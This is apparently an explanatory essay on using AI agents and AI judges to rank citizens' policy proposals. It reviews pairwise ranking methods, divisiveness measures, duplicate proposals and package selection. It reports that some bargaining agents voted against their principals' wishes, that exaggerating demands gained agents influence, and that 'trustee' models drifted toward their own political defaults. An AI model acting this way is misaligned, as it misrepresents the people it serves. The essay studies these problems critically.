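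### Agents trained by the people they represent

Most of these agents had only a short description of their voter, and a conversation might give them more information. *Training AI to Govern for Us* describes a class at Stanford's business school in which 30 undergraduates voted yes or no on ten real shareholder proposals. Each student then trained an agent, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, by talking to it about their views.

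On average, the agents matched 62% of their students' votes, but two agents matched all ten. Of the two students they represented, one had asked her agent for the questions it expected her to find hardest, and the other had told his agent to argue with him. The teachers think both approaches are promising, and point out that agents choosing at random would almost never produce two perfect scores.

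Coin tossing is too easy a standard, though. If every agent had a 62% chance of getting each vote right, there would be about a 3% chance that at least two of the 30 would get a perfect score, and a higher chance if some students were easier to predict. The teachers also singled out these two methods after seeing the scores. A fairer test would assign the interview methods at random and compare the agents with a rule that always votes with the class majority.

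A week later, the same agents bargained over three of the most divisive proposals, using tokens to buy each other's votes. One agent voted against its student's wishes on all three. Another switched sides on the proposal its student cared about most. Many spent tokens on votes that were already going their way.

The teachers' explanation is that the agents had learned which way their students would vote, but not how much those students cared. This is an argument for training agents on pairwise choices, which force people to prioritise.

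### Agents that argue with each other

In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) studied agents that discuss policy before the group decides. At first, agents representing invented people wrote joint statements on governing swarms of AI agents. They agreed so quickly that all 1,000 discussions ended at the earliest possible round. The researchers then switched to a task with built-in conflict, in which agents divided a budget among four priorities, including limits on government surveillance and consent for the use of personal data.

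*DOCKET* found that AI-written comments on American regulations were similarly mild. GPT-5-mini asked for a change to the draft rule in 86% of its claims, compared with 44% for people. The models also spread their comments evenly across provisions, while people concentrated on a few. A simulated public like this would rank proposals poorly, because it would miss the strong feelings that push a few of them to the top.

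Anthis and colleagues then ran 5,947 budget discussions to find out what gives an agent influence. They varied each agent's instructions at random and measured how similar the final budget was to the one its persona wanted. They calculated similarity as 100 minus half the sum of the absolute differences between the two budgets, in percentage points. If a persona wants a 40/30/20/10 split and the group settles on 25/25/25/25, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15, so the similarity is 80.

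Agents had more influence when instructed in their persona to write longer messages, be less cooperative, or state the percentages they wanted. Telling them to exaggerate those percentages also increased their influence, but less than telling them to state the percentages honestly. Agents that spoke later also had more influence. Claude Opus 5 had more influence than the other four models, and Mistral Large had less. Telling an agent to use structured logic instead of personal stories had no significant effect.

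Two people with equally good arguments could end up with unequal influence because one of them wrote a better prompt. Pairwise voting without discussion avoids most of this problem, since each verdict counts once however long its reasoning is, but people also lose whatever they might have learned from the discussion.

In the last part of the study, 746 Americans tried three procedures. Their average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 when they joined four AI agents in a discussion, 6.9 when an agent interviewed them and then spoke for them, and 6.1 when a single AI interviewed them and wrote the budget alone.

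The researchers report that agents closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and taking part in person, based on one questionnaire. The same calculation gives 58% using participants' direct comparisons of the three procedures, and 40% using the ratings they gave during the discussions. On fairness, agents closed 82% of the gap, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant.

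These ratings measure how people felt about the process, which is important for a public consultation, but not whether the agents chose as those people would have. Participants generally said their agent had represented them accurately. But they changed their own budgets by an average of 13.9 percentage points when an agent spoke for them, and by 15.4 when they took part themselves. An agent that accurately represents someone's views from before the process may therefore misrepresent their views afterwards.

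### How a high correlation can hide a different top five

Two rankings of 100 proposals can correlate almost perfectly and still share none of their top five, because swapping the top five with the next five barely changes the correlation. Errors spread across the whole list also change the top more than a reader might expect from the correlation. The table shows how many of the top five proposals two rankings of 100 would share on average, if the ratings in both follow a bell curve.

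| Correlation between the ratings | Kendall's τ | Shared proposals in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.49 | 2.0 |
| 0.90 | 0.71 | 3.2 |
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 3.7 |
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 4.4 |

With a correlation of 0.9, which social scientists would usually call excellent, almost two of the five funded proposals here would be different. The Brazilian ranking built from a 5% sample and a model's predictions had a correlation of about 0.87 across 67 policies, so it would be expected to get about three of the top five right.

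The top of the list changes easily because it holds only a few proposals and many others are close behind. A small error can push a proposal out of the top five, while the same error in the middle of the list moves it from 48th to 53rd, which matters little.

Organisers should report how many of the top five or ten proposals match, as well as the correlation between the AI and human rankings. They also need a baseline for the number of matches, because people's own top five is uncertain. They can get one by splitting the human voters into two random halves and counting how many of the top five the halves share. An AI ranking that shares three of the people's top five has done about as well as can be expected if the halves also share only three, but it has missed two clear favourites if the halves share all five.

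### When people's votes are the wrong test

All of these tests treat people's choices as the right answer. That suits an agent that represents a person or simulates a public, but not one that assesses merit, such as Policy Synth's judge. If an assessor agreed perfectly with the vote, the organiser would learn nothing new from it.

Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, connect this to an old argument about politicians. A *delegate* votes as the constituents would. A *trustee* votes for what would serve them best, as Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol he would do in 1774. The researchers had four models from OpenAI and Anthropic play both roles for 100 invented Americans. As a delegate, the model predicted the person's vote. As a trustee, it estimated from 0 to 100 how well off the person would be after a "yes" and after a "no", in each of the next six five-year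 periods. One version of the method adds these up as

U = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅

and votes for the option with the higher total. The closer α is to 1, the more the distant future counts.

On policies where experts broadly agree, trustees that weighted the long term agreed with the experts more than delegates did. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% among delegates to nearly 100% among these trustees. But on contested policies, the trustees' votes moved towards the model's default opinion, which is the one it gave when it wasn't representing anyone. GPT-4o's votes matched its default 63% of the time as a delegate and 83% as a long-term trustee. Across the models, support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%. The shifts were largest for Republican and low-income profiles.

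Both results could have the same cause, though Fulay and colleagues present them as a trade-off between expertise and bias. On every policy where the experts agreed, the models' default opinion already matched theirs. The trustees may therefore have moved towards the models' default opinions in both cases, and looked wise only where those opinions matched the experts'. Most crowd proposals, such as where to put a bus lane, have no settled expert answer. On those, a judge asked what is best for people in the long run could be ranking proposals largely by its own political opinions.

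Testing whether an AI judge can recognise merit requires comparing it with experts, and there is little such evidence for policy. In *PolicyLLM* (2026), AI scores for written answers to policy questions correlated at 0.87 with scores from doctoral candidates in public policy. That is strong agreement, but the AI and the candidates followed the same marking scheme, which told them what to look for. Policy Synth gives its judge only the words "important and practical". A written scheme would probably bring an AI judge closer to the experts in a consultation too, but someone would have to decide how much cost, fairness and speed should count.

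*Street-Level AI* (2025) found far less agreement when models ranked people by their need for homelessness services. The models' rankings had almost no correlation with the official scores, and in some cases a negative one. They were also poor at predicting who received services. The official scores may be flawed, so this doesn't prove that the models were wrong. But caseworkers know things that aren't in the file, just as a traffic engineer knows things that aren't in a proposal about a junction.

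A consultation could run its own test by asking several experts to judge a few hundred of its pairs, without seeing the AI's verdicts or each other's. The experts' agreement limits how high any judge can score against them. If two experts' ratings have a correlation of 0.6 because each makes independent errors around the same underlying order, a perfect judge's correlation with either of them would be only √0.6, or about 0.77. Its correlation with the average of five such experts could reach 0.94. An AI judge that scores 0.75 against one expert may therefore be nearly perfect, while one that scores 0.75 against the average of five would be well below the maximum.

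## What a single list leaves out

A ranking would lose information even if every rater, human or AI, were perfectly consistent. It shows that one proposal placed above another, but not whether raters who preferred the lower one strongly oppose the higher one, whether either proposal is good, or what the two would cost together.

### One list from two different electorates

Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026), in *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, give an example with six chatbots, which could just as well be six proposals, a to f. In the first electorate, 60% of people rank them a, b, c, d, e, f, and the other 40% rank them in the opposite order. The second electorate has ten groups of equal size, with these orders:

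| Groups 1 to 5 | Groups 6 to 10 |
|---|---|
| a, b, c, f, d, e | a, d, e, f, c, b |
| c, b, d, f, e, a | a, d, e, f, b, c |
| c, d, a, f, b, e | b, c, e, f, a, d |
| a, e, b, f, d, c | b, c, e, f, d, a |
| b, e, d, f, a, c | a, c, d, f, e, b |

In both electorates, the proposal that comes earlier in the alphabet wins every head-to-head contest by 60% to 40%. Win rate and Bradley–Terry use only these totals, so they produce the same list for both, from a to f. If the organiser funds the top three, everyone in the second electorate gets their favourite, but 40% of people in the first get the three proposals they like least.

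In both electorates, 40% of people prefer f to a, 40% prefer f to b, and 40% prefer f to c. In the first, the same people hold all three preferences, while in the second nobody does. More verdicts would not reveal this difference, because it depends on which combination of verdicts each person gives.

Haghtalab and colleagues use a test called *local stability*. A shortlist of k proposals passes if, for every proposal x left off it,

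share of people who prefer x to everything on the shortlist ≤ 1/k

For a shortlist of three, the limit is 33%. In the first electorate, 40% of voters prefer f to all of a, b and c, so that shortlist fails. Replacing c with f makes it pass. A full ranking is locally stable if its top one, top two, top three and so on all pass.

One method for ranking the proposals builds shortlists in rounds. It picks a few proposals that suit as many people as possible, sets those people aside, and picks a smaller batch for everyone else. It builds shortlists of one, two, four, eight proposals and so on this way, then joins them into a single ranking, skipping repeats.

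The method's proof limits the share of people who prefer an omitted proposal to about 16/k for a single shortlist of k proposals, and about 64/k for the ranking. With five proposals, both limits are above 100%, so the proof is no help with lists that short.

The simulation results are more encouraging. Haghtalab and colleagues used LMArena votes to rank 20 leading chatbots separately for 20 categories of prompt, then simulated users whose preferences were scattered around those rankings. When the scatter was small, the Bradley–Terry top four and top five both failed the test. With moderate scatter, only the top five failed, and with large scatter nothing failed, because no big groups remained. The new method passed at every list length, as did a simpler version without a proof. However, the users were simulated, and their groups were based on types of prompt rather than politics.

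This method requires a series of answers from each rater, with software choosing each pair based on earlier answers. The number of answers needed grows roughly in proportion to k. One-off verdicts are useless for this, and a typical volunteer's verdicts are not much better. A New Jersey worker who answered about 31 of the 4,560 possible pairs would almost never have compared one statement with each of the top three.

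AI agents can answer hundreds of linked questions, which removes the practical obstacle. But an AI judge that assesses merit is a single rater, however many verdicts it gives, so there is no minority to protect. The method makes sense only if the agents represent different people and disagree where those people do.

### Whether AI raters disagree where people do

Models often agree with each other more than with people. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), eight models judged whether an argument would change someone's mind. GPT-5.5 matched people's answers best, but its agreement with them was only 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models agreed with one another considerably more. A pool of such models could therefore agree about a proposal that splits the public.

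Asking one model for several perspectives may not fix this. *Bridging the Gap* (2025) tried it on messages that some people find offensive and others don't. The models reproduced the spread of opinion poorly, and in one case predicted that the annotators would all agree when they had split.

Disagreement between models could, however, help an organiser find contested proposals, although it would not show which people are on each side. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 13 models classified texts that human coders had already classified. In the studies with more reliable human coding, the models' agreement with a human coder fell from about 0.89 on clear texts to 0.66 on texts that divided the humans. The models also disagreed with each other much more on those texts.

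Some groups may suffer more than others. *DOCKET* found that the positions in AI-written comments on US regulations were closer to those of industry and government than to those of workers' organisations, advocacy groups and individuals. On points that labour groups had raised, the models argued both sides 33% of the time, compared with 17% on other points. The size of the labour gap varied a lot with the model used to measure it, but the gap also appeared with other models. For a consultation about jobs, like New Jersey's, this is a good reason not to replace workers with simulated ones.

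### Finding the proposals that divide people

An organiser can keep the single list and add a second number for how much each proposal divides the raters. Navarrete, Macedo and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Political Divisiveness using Online Participation data*, developed such a measure for two online consultations during that year's presidential elections in France and Brazil. The French site had 120 proposals from the candidates' programmes. The Brazilian site was Brazucracia, and Gudiño and colleagues later tried to predict its voters' choices with language models.

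For each proposal i, the measure takes every rival j and splits the raters into those who chose i over j and those who chose j over i. It then compares i's win rate in the two groups and averages the gaps:

D_i = Σ |S_i(chose i over j) − S_i(chose j over i)| / (N − 1)

S_i is the proposal's win rate within a group, and N is the number of proposals. The organiser doesn't need to know anyone's age, sex or politics.

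In France, the most divisive proposal was a constituent assembly to create a Sixth Republic, with a D of 54%. It ranked 11th, so the list alone made it look like a fairly safe choice. In Brazil, more privatisation ranked 52nd of 67 and was the second most divisive proposal, winning 75% of its comparisons among right-wing participants and 12% among left-wing ones. Divisiveness had almost no relation to win rate in France (R² below 3%) and a weak one in Brazil (about 12%), so it adds information the ranking doesn't contain.

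Navarrete and colleagues suggest using divisive proposals as topics for discussion or bargaining. One group might accept a proposal it considers unimportant if the other group cares strongly about it.

Measuring divisiveness takes much more data than ranking proposals by win rate. In France, a sample of 40,000 preferences was enough to approximate the full win-rate ranking, but the same accuracy for divisiveness took about 300,000. *Measuring and Controlling Divisiveness in Rank Aggregation* (2023) found that removing comparisons at random can badly distort the order of divisiveness, especially with many issues. Adding enough fake rankings can also change that order, and AI agents would make fake rankings easy to produce.

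The formula also inflates D when each rater gives few answers, because the choice between i and j itself counts as a win for i among raters who chose i and a loss among those who chose j. If each rater compares i with ten others, D will be about 10 percentage points even if all raters share the same preferences apart from random noise. If each rater compares i only once, D is 100% for every proposal. Leaving the comparison between i and j out of the win rates would remove this distortion, but it requires several answers from each rater about the same proposal.

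AI agents can easily supply that many answers, but the result measures disagreement among the agents, which is useful only if it resembles disagreement among the public. If a single agent judges the proposals on merit, there are no groups to compare.

### When two people submit nearly the same idea

Crowds often submit the same idea twice in slightly different words. Suppose A beats B by 60% to 40%. Someone then submits B′, a slightly worse version of B, and everyone ranks it just below B.

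| | Against A | Against B | Against B′ | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| B′ | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B now comes first, although 60% of raters still prefer A. If every pair meets equally often, Bradley–Terry gives the same order.

The reversal depends on raters agreeing about which copy is better. If they split evenly between B and B′, B's win rate is 45% and A stays first. B overtakes A only if it beats B′ more than 80% of the time. People who see two nearly identical bus-lane proposals might well choose at random. AI judges can disagree about the bus lane and still share a preference for headings or confident prose, in which case nearly all of them will pick the same copy, making the reversal more likely.

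Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, measured how much added copies could change a ranking of 55 chatbots based on about 100,000 human votes. For each chatbot, they found the competitor whose copies would help it most and added ten copies with the same results as the original. Most chatbots rose by one to seven places, and one went from 19th to 4th.

The problem predates chatbots. Bradley–Terry behaves like the Borda count, a voting system that gives a candidate points for each rival ranked below them. Fleisig and colleagues note that Kiribati uses the Borda count in some elections, and that researchers have documented people there nominating extra candidates to help their favourite.

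Submitting copies of a proposal can help the submitter even when all raters have the same preferences. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that each copy gives the submitter another chance to rank high by luck, as with the submitter who sent in 50 versions of an average proposal. This advantage shrinks as the number of comparisons grows, so inexpensive AI verdicts help reduce it. More comparisons do not shrink the reversal in the table, because it comes from the raters' actual preferences.

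Policy Synth's genetic algorithm may create near-copies itself, leaving a successful solution surrounded by its own descendants.

Several methods try to fix this within the rating formula, with mixed results:

- Fleisig and colleagues gave more weight to wins by the stronger chatbots. This cut the largest rise from 15 places to 8, but the average rise went up slightly, from 2.7 places to 2.8.
- Hays and colleagues ask each submitter to rank their own entries. If the ratings contradict that order, all the entries involved get the lowest of their ratings. This works well in simulations, but a submitter could avoid it by using several names, and it doesn't apply to two residents who had the same idea independently.
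- Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, give less weight to texts that resemble others. They had GPT-4o-mini play three types of reader with different tastes in descriptions of Paris. Adding near-copies changed the top-rated topic from romance to art under the ordinary method, while the weighted ratings barely moved.

In the example, however, weighting by similarity would still leave B slightly ahead of A if B and B′ each got half of A's weight. The method's guarantee assumes that raters see little difference between near-copies, but here everyone prefers B to B′.

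The organiser could also stop comparing B with B′. A would then win 60% of its comparisons and each copy 40%. But a third proposal that does unusually well against B would still benefit from being compared with both copies.

Merging duplicates before the ranking starts solves both problems. A language model can find likely duplicates, but a person should approve each merge. Two proposals for a bus lane on the same street may differ in who pays for it, which could be the most important thing about them.

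### Strong preferences and weak ones

A verdict records which proposal a rater prefers, but not how strongly. A proposal that most people slightly prefer can therefore rank above one that a minority badly needs.

Suppose three people each compare A and B many times. Two of them pick A 80% of the time, and the third picks A only 1% of the time. A wins about 54% of the comparisons and ranks first. But fitting a Bradley–Terry model to each person's choices separately and averaging the gaps puts B ahead by about 106 Elo points.

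Procaccia and colleagues prove that no method can reliably recover the average strength of preference from pooled pairwise choices, even with unlimited data and only two raters and two options. The proof wouldn't apply if the organiser recorded who gave each verdict and each person answered often enough.

Consistency is a poor measure of how much someone cares. A person might choose blue buses over green ones every time without caring much about the color. It is easier to mistake consistency for strength of preference when the judges are AI agents, because some of them report a probability with each verdict. A probability of 99% means that the model is almost certain to pick proposal A over proposal B, but A may be only slightly better.

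Asking for a graded answer is more direct. In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026), programmers and models compared pairs of code snippets and rated their preferences on a six-point scale. The spread of GPT-5's ratings closely matched the experts' on every quality except commenting, while Llama 3 70B's spread was systematically different. Some models can therefore imitate graded preferences, but experts' opinions on code are probably easier to imitate than residents' opinions on a housing plan.

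### The best of a bad list

Only the differences between ratings are meaningful, so a rating of 1700 on a list that averages 1500 shows that a proposal is better than most of the others. It doesn't show that a city should adopt the proposal, because one would come first even if all of them were unworkable.

The French consultation avoided this by asking participants to mark the proposals they agreed with and then rank those. The marks show how many people support each proposal. The process was also quick, and the site collected more than a million pairwise preferences from fewer than 2,000 people.

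In a purely pairwise system, the organiser can add "change nothing" to the list as an ordinary proposal. Any proposal that ranks below it is judged worse than doing nothing. The organiser can also let raters answer that neither proposal is acceptable. Policy Synth's judge can already choose "Neither", but this could mean that both proposals are bad or that they are equally good, so those should be separate answers.

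AI judges may choose an option such as "Neither should be adopted" too rarely or too often. They may be too generous to proposals, since the AI-written comments in *DOCKET* seldom opposed a regulation. They may also use the option to avoid choosing between proposals. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) gave models and people the option "Unknown/Hard to Say" in questions about court opinions. For most models, the most common disagreement was that the model chose this option and a person took a side. The models did use it more on questions that divided people, so evasion was not the only reason they chose it. "Neither should be adopted" is still safer wording than "hard to say" because it commits the judge to a position.

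Some proposals also need expert review, however highly raters score them. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) covers 31 ideas from members of the public for preventing political manipulation with AI. At least one expert on the research team considered 9 of them legally or technically impossible. One of the 9 was government legal action against news organisations that spread fake news. The public had given this idea an average agreement of 5.8 out of 7, and a popular vote would have ranked it with no warning that it might be impossible.

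### Proposals that lead on different criteria

A single list also hides the reasons for a proposal's rank. One proposal might be the cheapest and another the fairest, but if most raters care about speed, neither will be near the top.

*CrowDEA* (Baba, Li and Kashima, 2020) replaces the list with a map that gives each idea a position in two or three dimensions. Each rater is assigned a direction, which represents what that rater values. The further an idea lies in a rater's direction, the more that rater should like it. An idea that comes first in at least one direction is a *frontier idea*. The software infers the positions, directions and frontier ideas from the pairwise choices, without being given the criteria in advance.

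The test covered five everyday questions, such as how to prevent cheating in exams. Each question had about 80 ideas and more than 63,000 choices by 158 to 257 people. The frontier ideas for the exam question included severe penalties, two versions of the exam paper, supervisors at the back of the room, and essay questions. A school might want to see all of these different approaches before deciding.

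To measure accuracy, the researchers had other people grade every idea on 15 to 30 criteria. They then compared the true top five on each criterion with the top five from each method, on a scale where 1 is perfect. For the exam question, Bradley–Terry scored 0.77 and CrowDEA in three dimensions scored 0.92. This comparison favors CrowDEA, because the researchers used the grades to find its best direction for each criterion, while Bradley–Terry had to use the same list for all of them. A rival method with the same advantage scored 0.80, so CrowDEA's lead over that method is better evidence of its accuracy. With only 20 raters, CrowDEA in two dimensions still scored above 0.8.

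The map depends on raters who value different things. If one AI judge gives every verdict, all the raters have the same direction and the map reduces to a single list. The organiser can instead tell the judge to compare the proposals on cost alone, then on fairness alone, and so on. AI judges make these extra rankings affordable, but the rankings cover only the criteria the organiser thought of. Baba and colleagues designed their method to find criteria the organiser missed.

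Models can also score proposals directly against written criteria, but they apply the criteria differently. In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) had six commercial models score AI policies from 0 to 100 on 31 criteria, grouped under five goals. Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 both gave the Digital Markets Act, a European law on large online platforms, 100 for competition, but gave it 2.5 and 0 respectively for industrial policy. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 generally spread their scores more widely.

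Carvão and colleagues think that models like Gemini and Grok detect the main theme and miss the rest. Their own software, which measures how close a text's meaning is to each criterion, gave the same law 50 for competition and 39 for industrial policy. But that software gives middling scores to almost everything, and can't distinguish a law that promotes something from one that restricts it. Without scores from human experts, it isn't clear which method is closer to the truth. Still, the study shows that changing the model can change a proposal's profile a great deal. An organiser should therefore publish the scores on each criterion separately, and test the models against a few experts before combining the scores into one number.

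### Cost and combinations

A ranked list treats each proposal as if the city would adopt it alone. The top proposal might use up the whole budget, while the second and third together would cost the same and do more good. Some proposals depend on each other. A congestion charge may look unfair without better buses, and better buses may look unaffordable without the charge, so both could rank low even if the combination is excellent. Other proposals overlap, so a city that funds the top two may pay twice to fix the same junction.

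Barnett and colleagues therefore rate whole packages. The score of a package is

F = α × harm reduction − β × cost + γ × public support

The weights α, β and γ reflect the decision-maker's priorities. Experts estimated the cost of each policy. Public support was measured by ratings of agreement and priority, which also capture some of the strength of feeling that a pairwise comparison leaves out. To estimate harm reduction, a language model rewrote three short stories about a future harm as if the package were in force, and OpenAI's o3-mini rated how severe and widespread the harm was in the original and rewritten versions. The 31 ideas on political manipulation make more than two billion possible packages, so a genetic algorithm searched for good ones.

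The weights largely determined the result. When only harm reduction counted, the best packages contained 7 to 15 policies, some of them impossible, compared with one or two policies when all three parts counted equally. This is partly because the formula adds up the costs of the policies but averages their public support, so each extra policy makes a package more expensive without necessarily making it more popular.

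The harm estimates are the weakest part. o3-mini's severity ratings correlated well with people's average ratings (0.79), but both the model and the people were rating fiction. If the model writes a story in which a policy works, the estimated harm will fall whether or not the policy would work in reality. Barnett and colleagues therefore describe the result as perceived harm reduction and offer the packages as a starting point for discussion.

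A consultation could use a simpler version after its first ranking. If it has ten finalists and can fund three, there are 120 possible packages and 7,140 pairs of packages, which is far too many for volunteers to compare but manageable for an AI judge. The judge would see each package's proposals and total cost. The organiser should first check that the judge accounts for interactions between proposals, for example by including a package that would fund the same junction twice.
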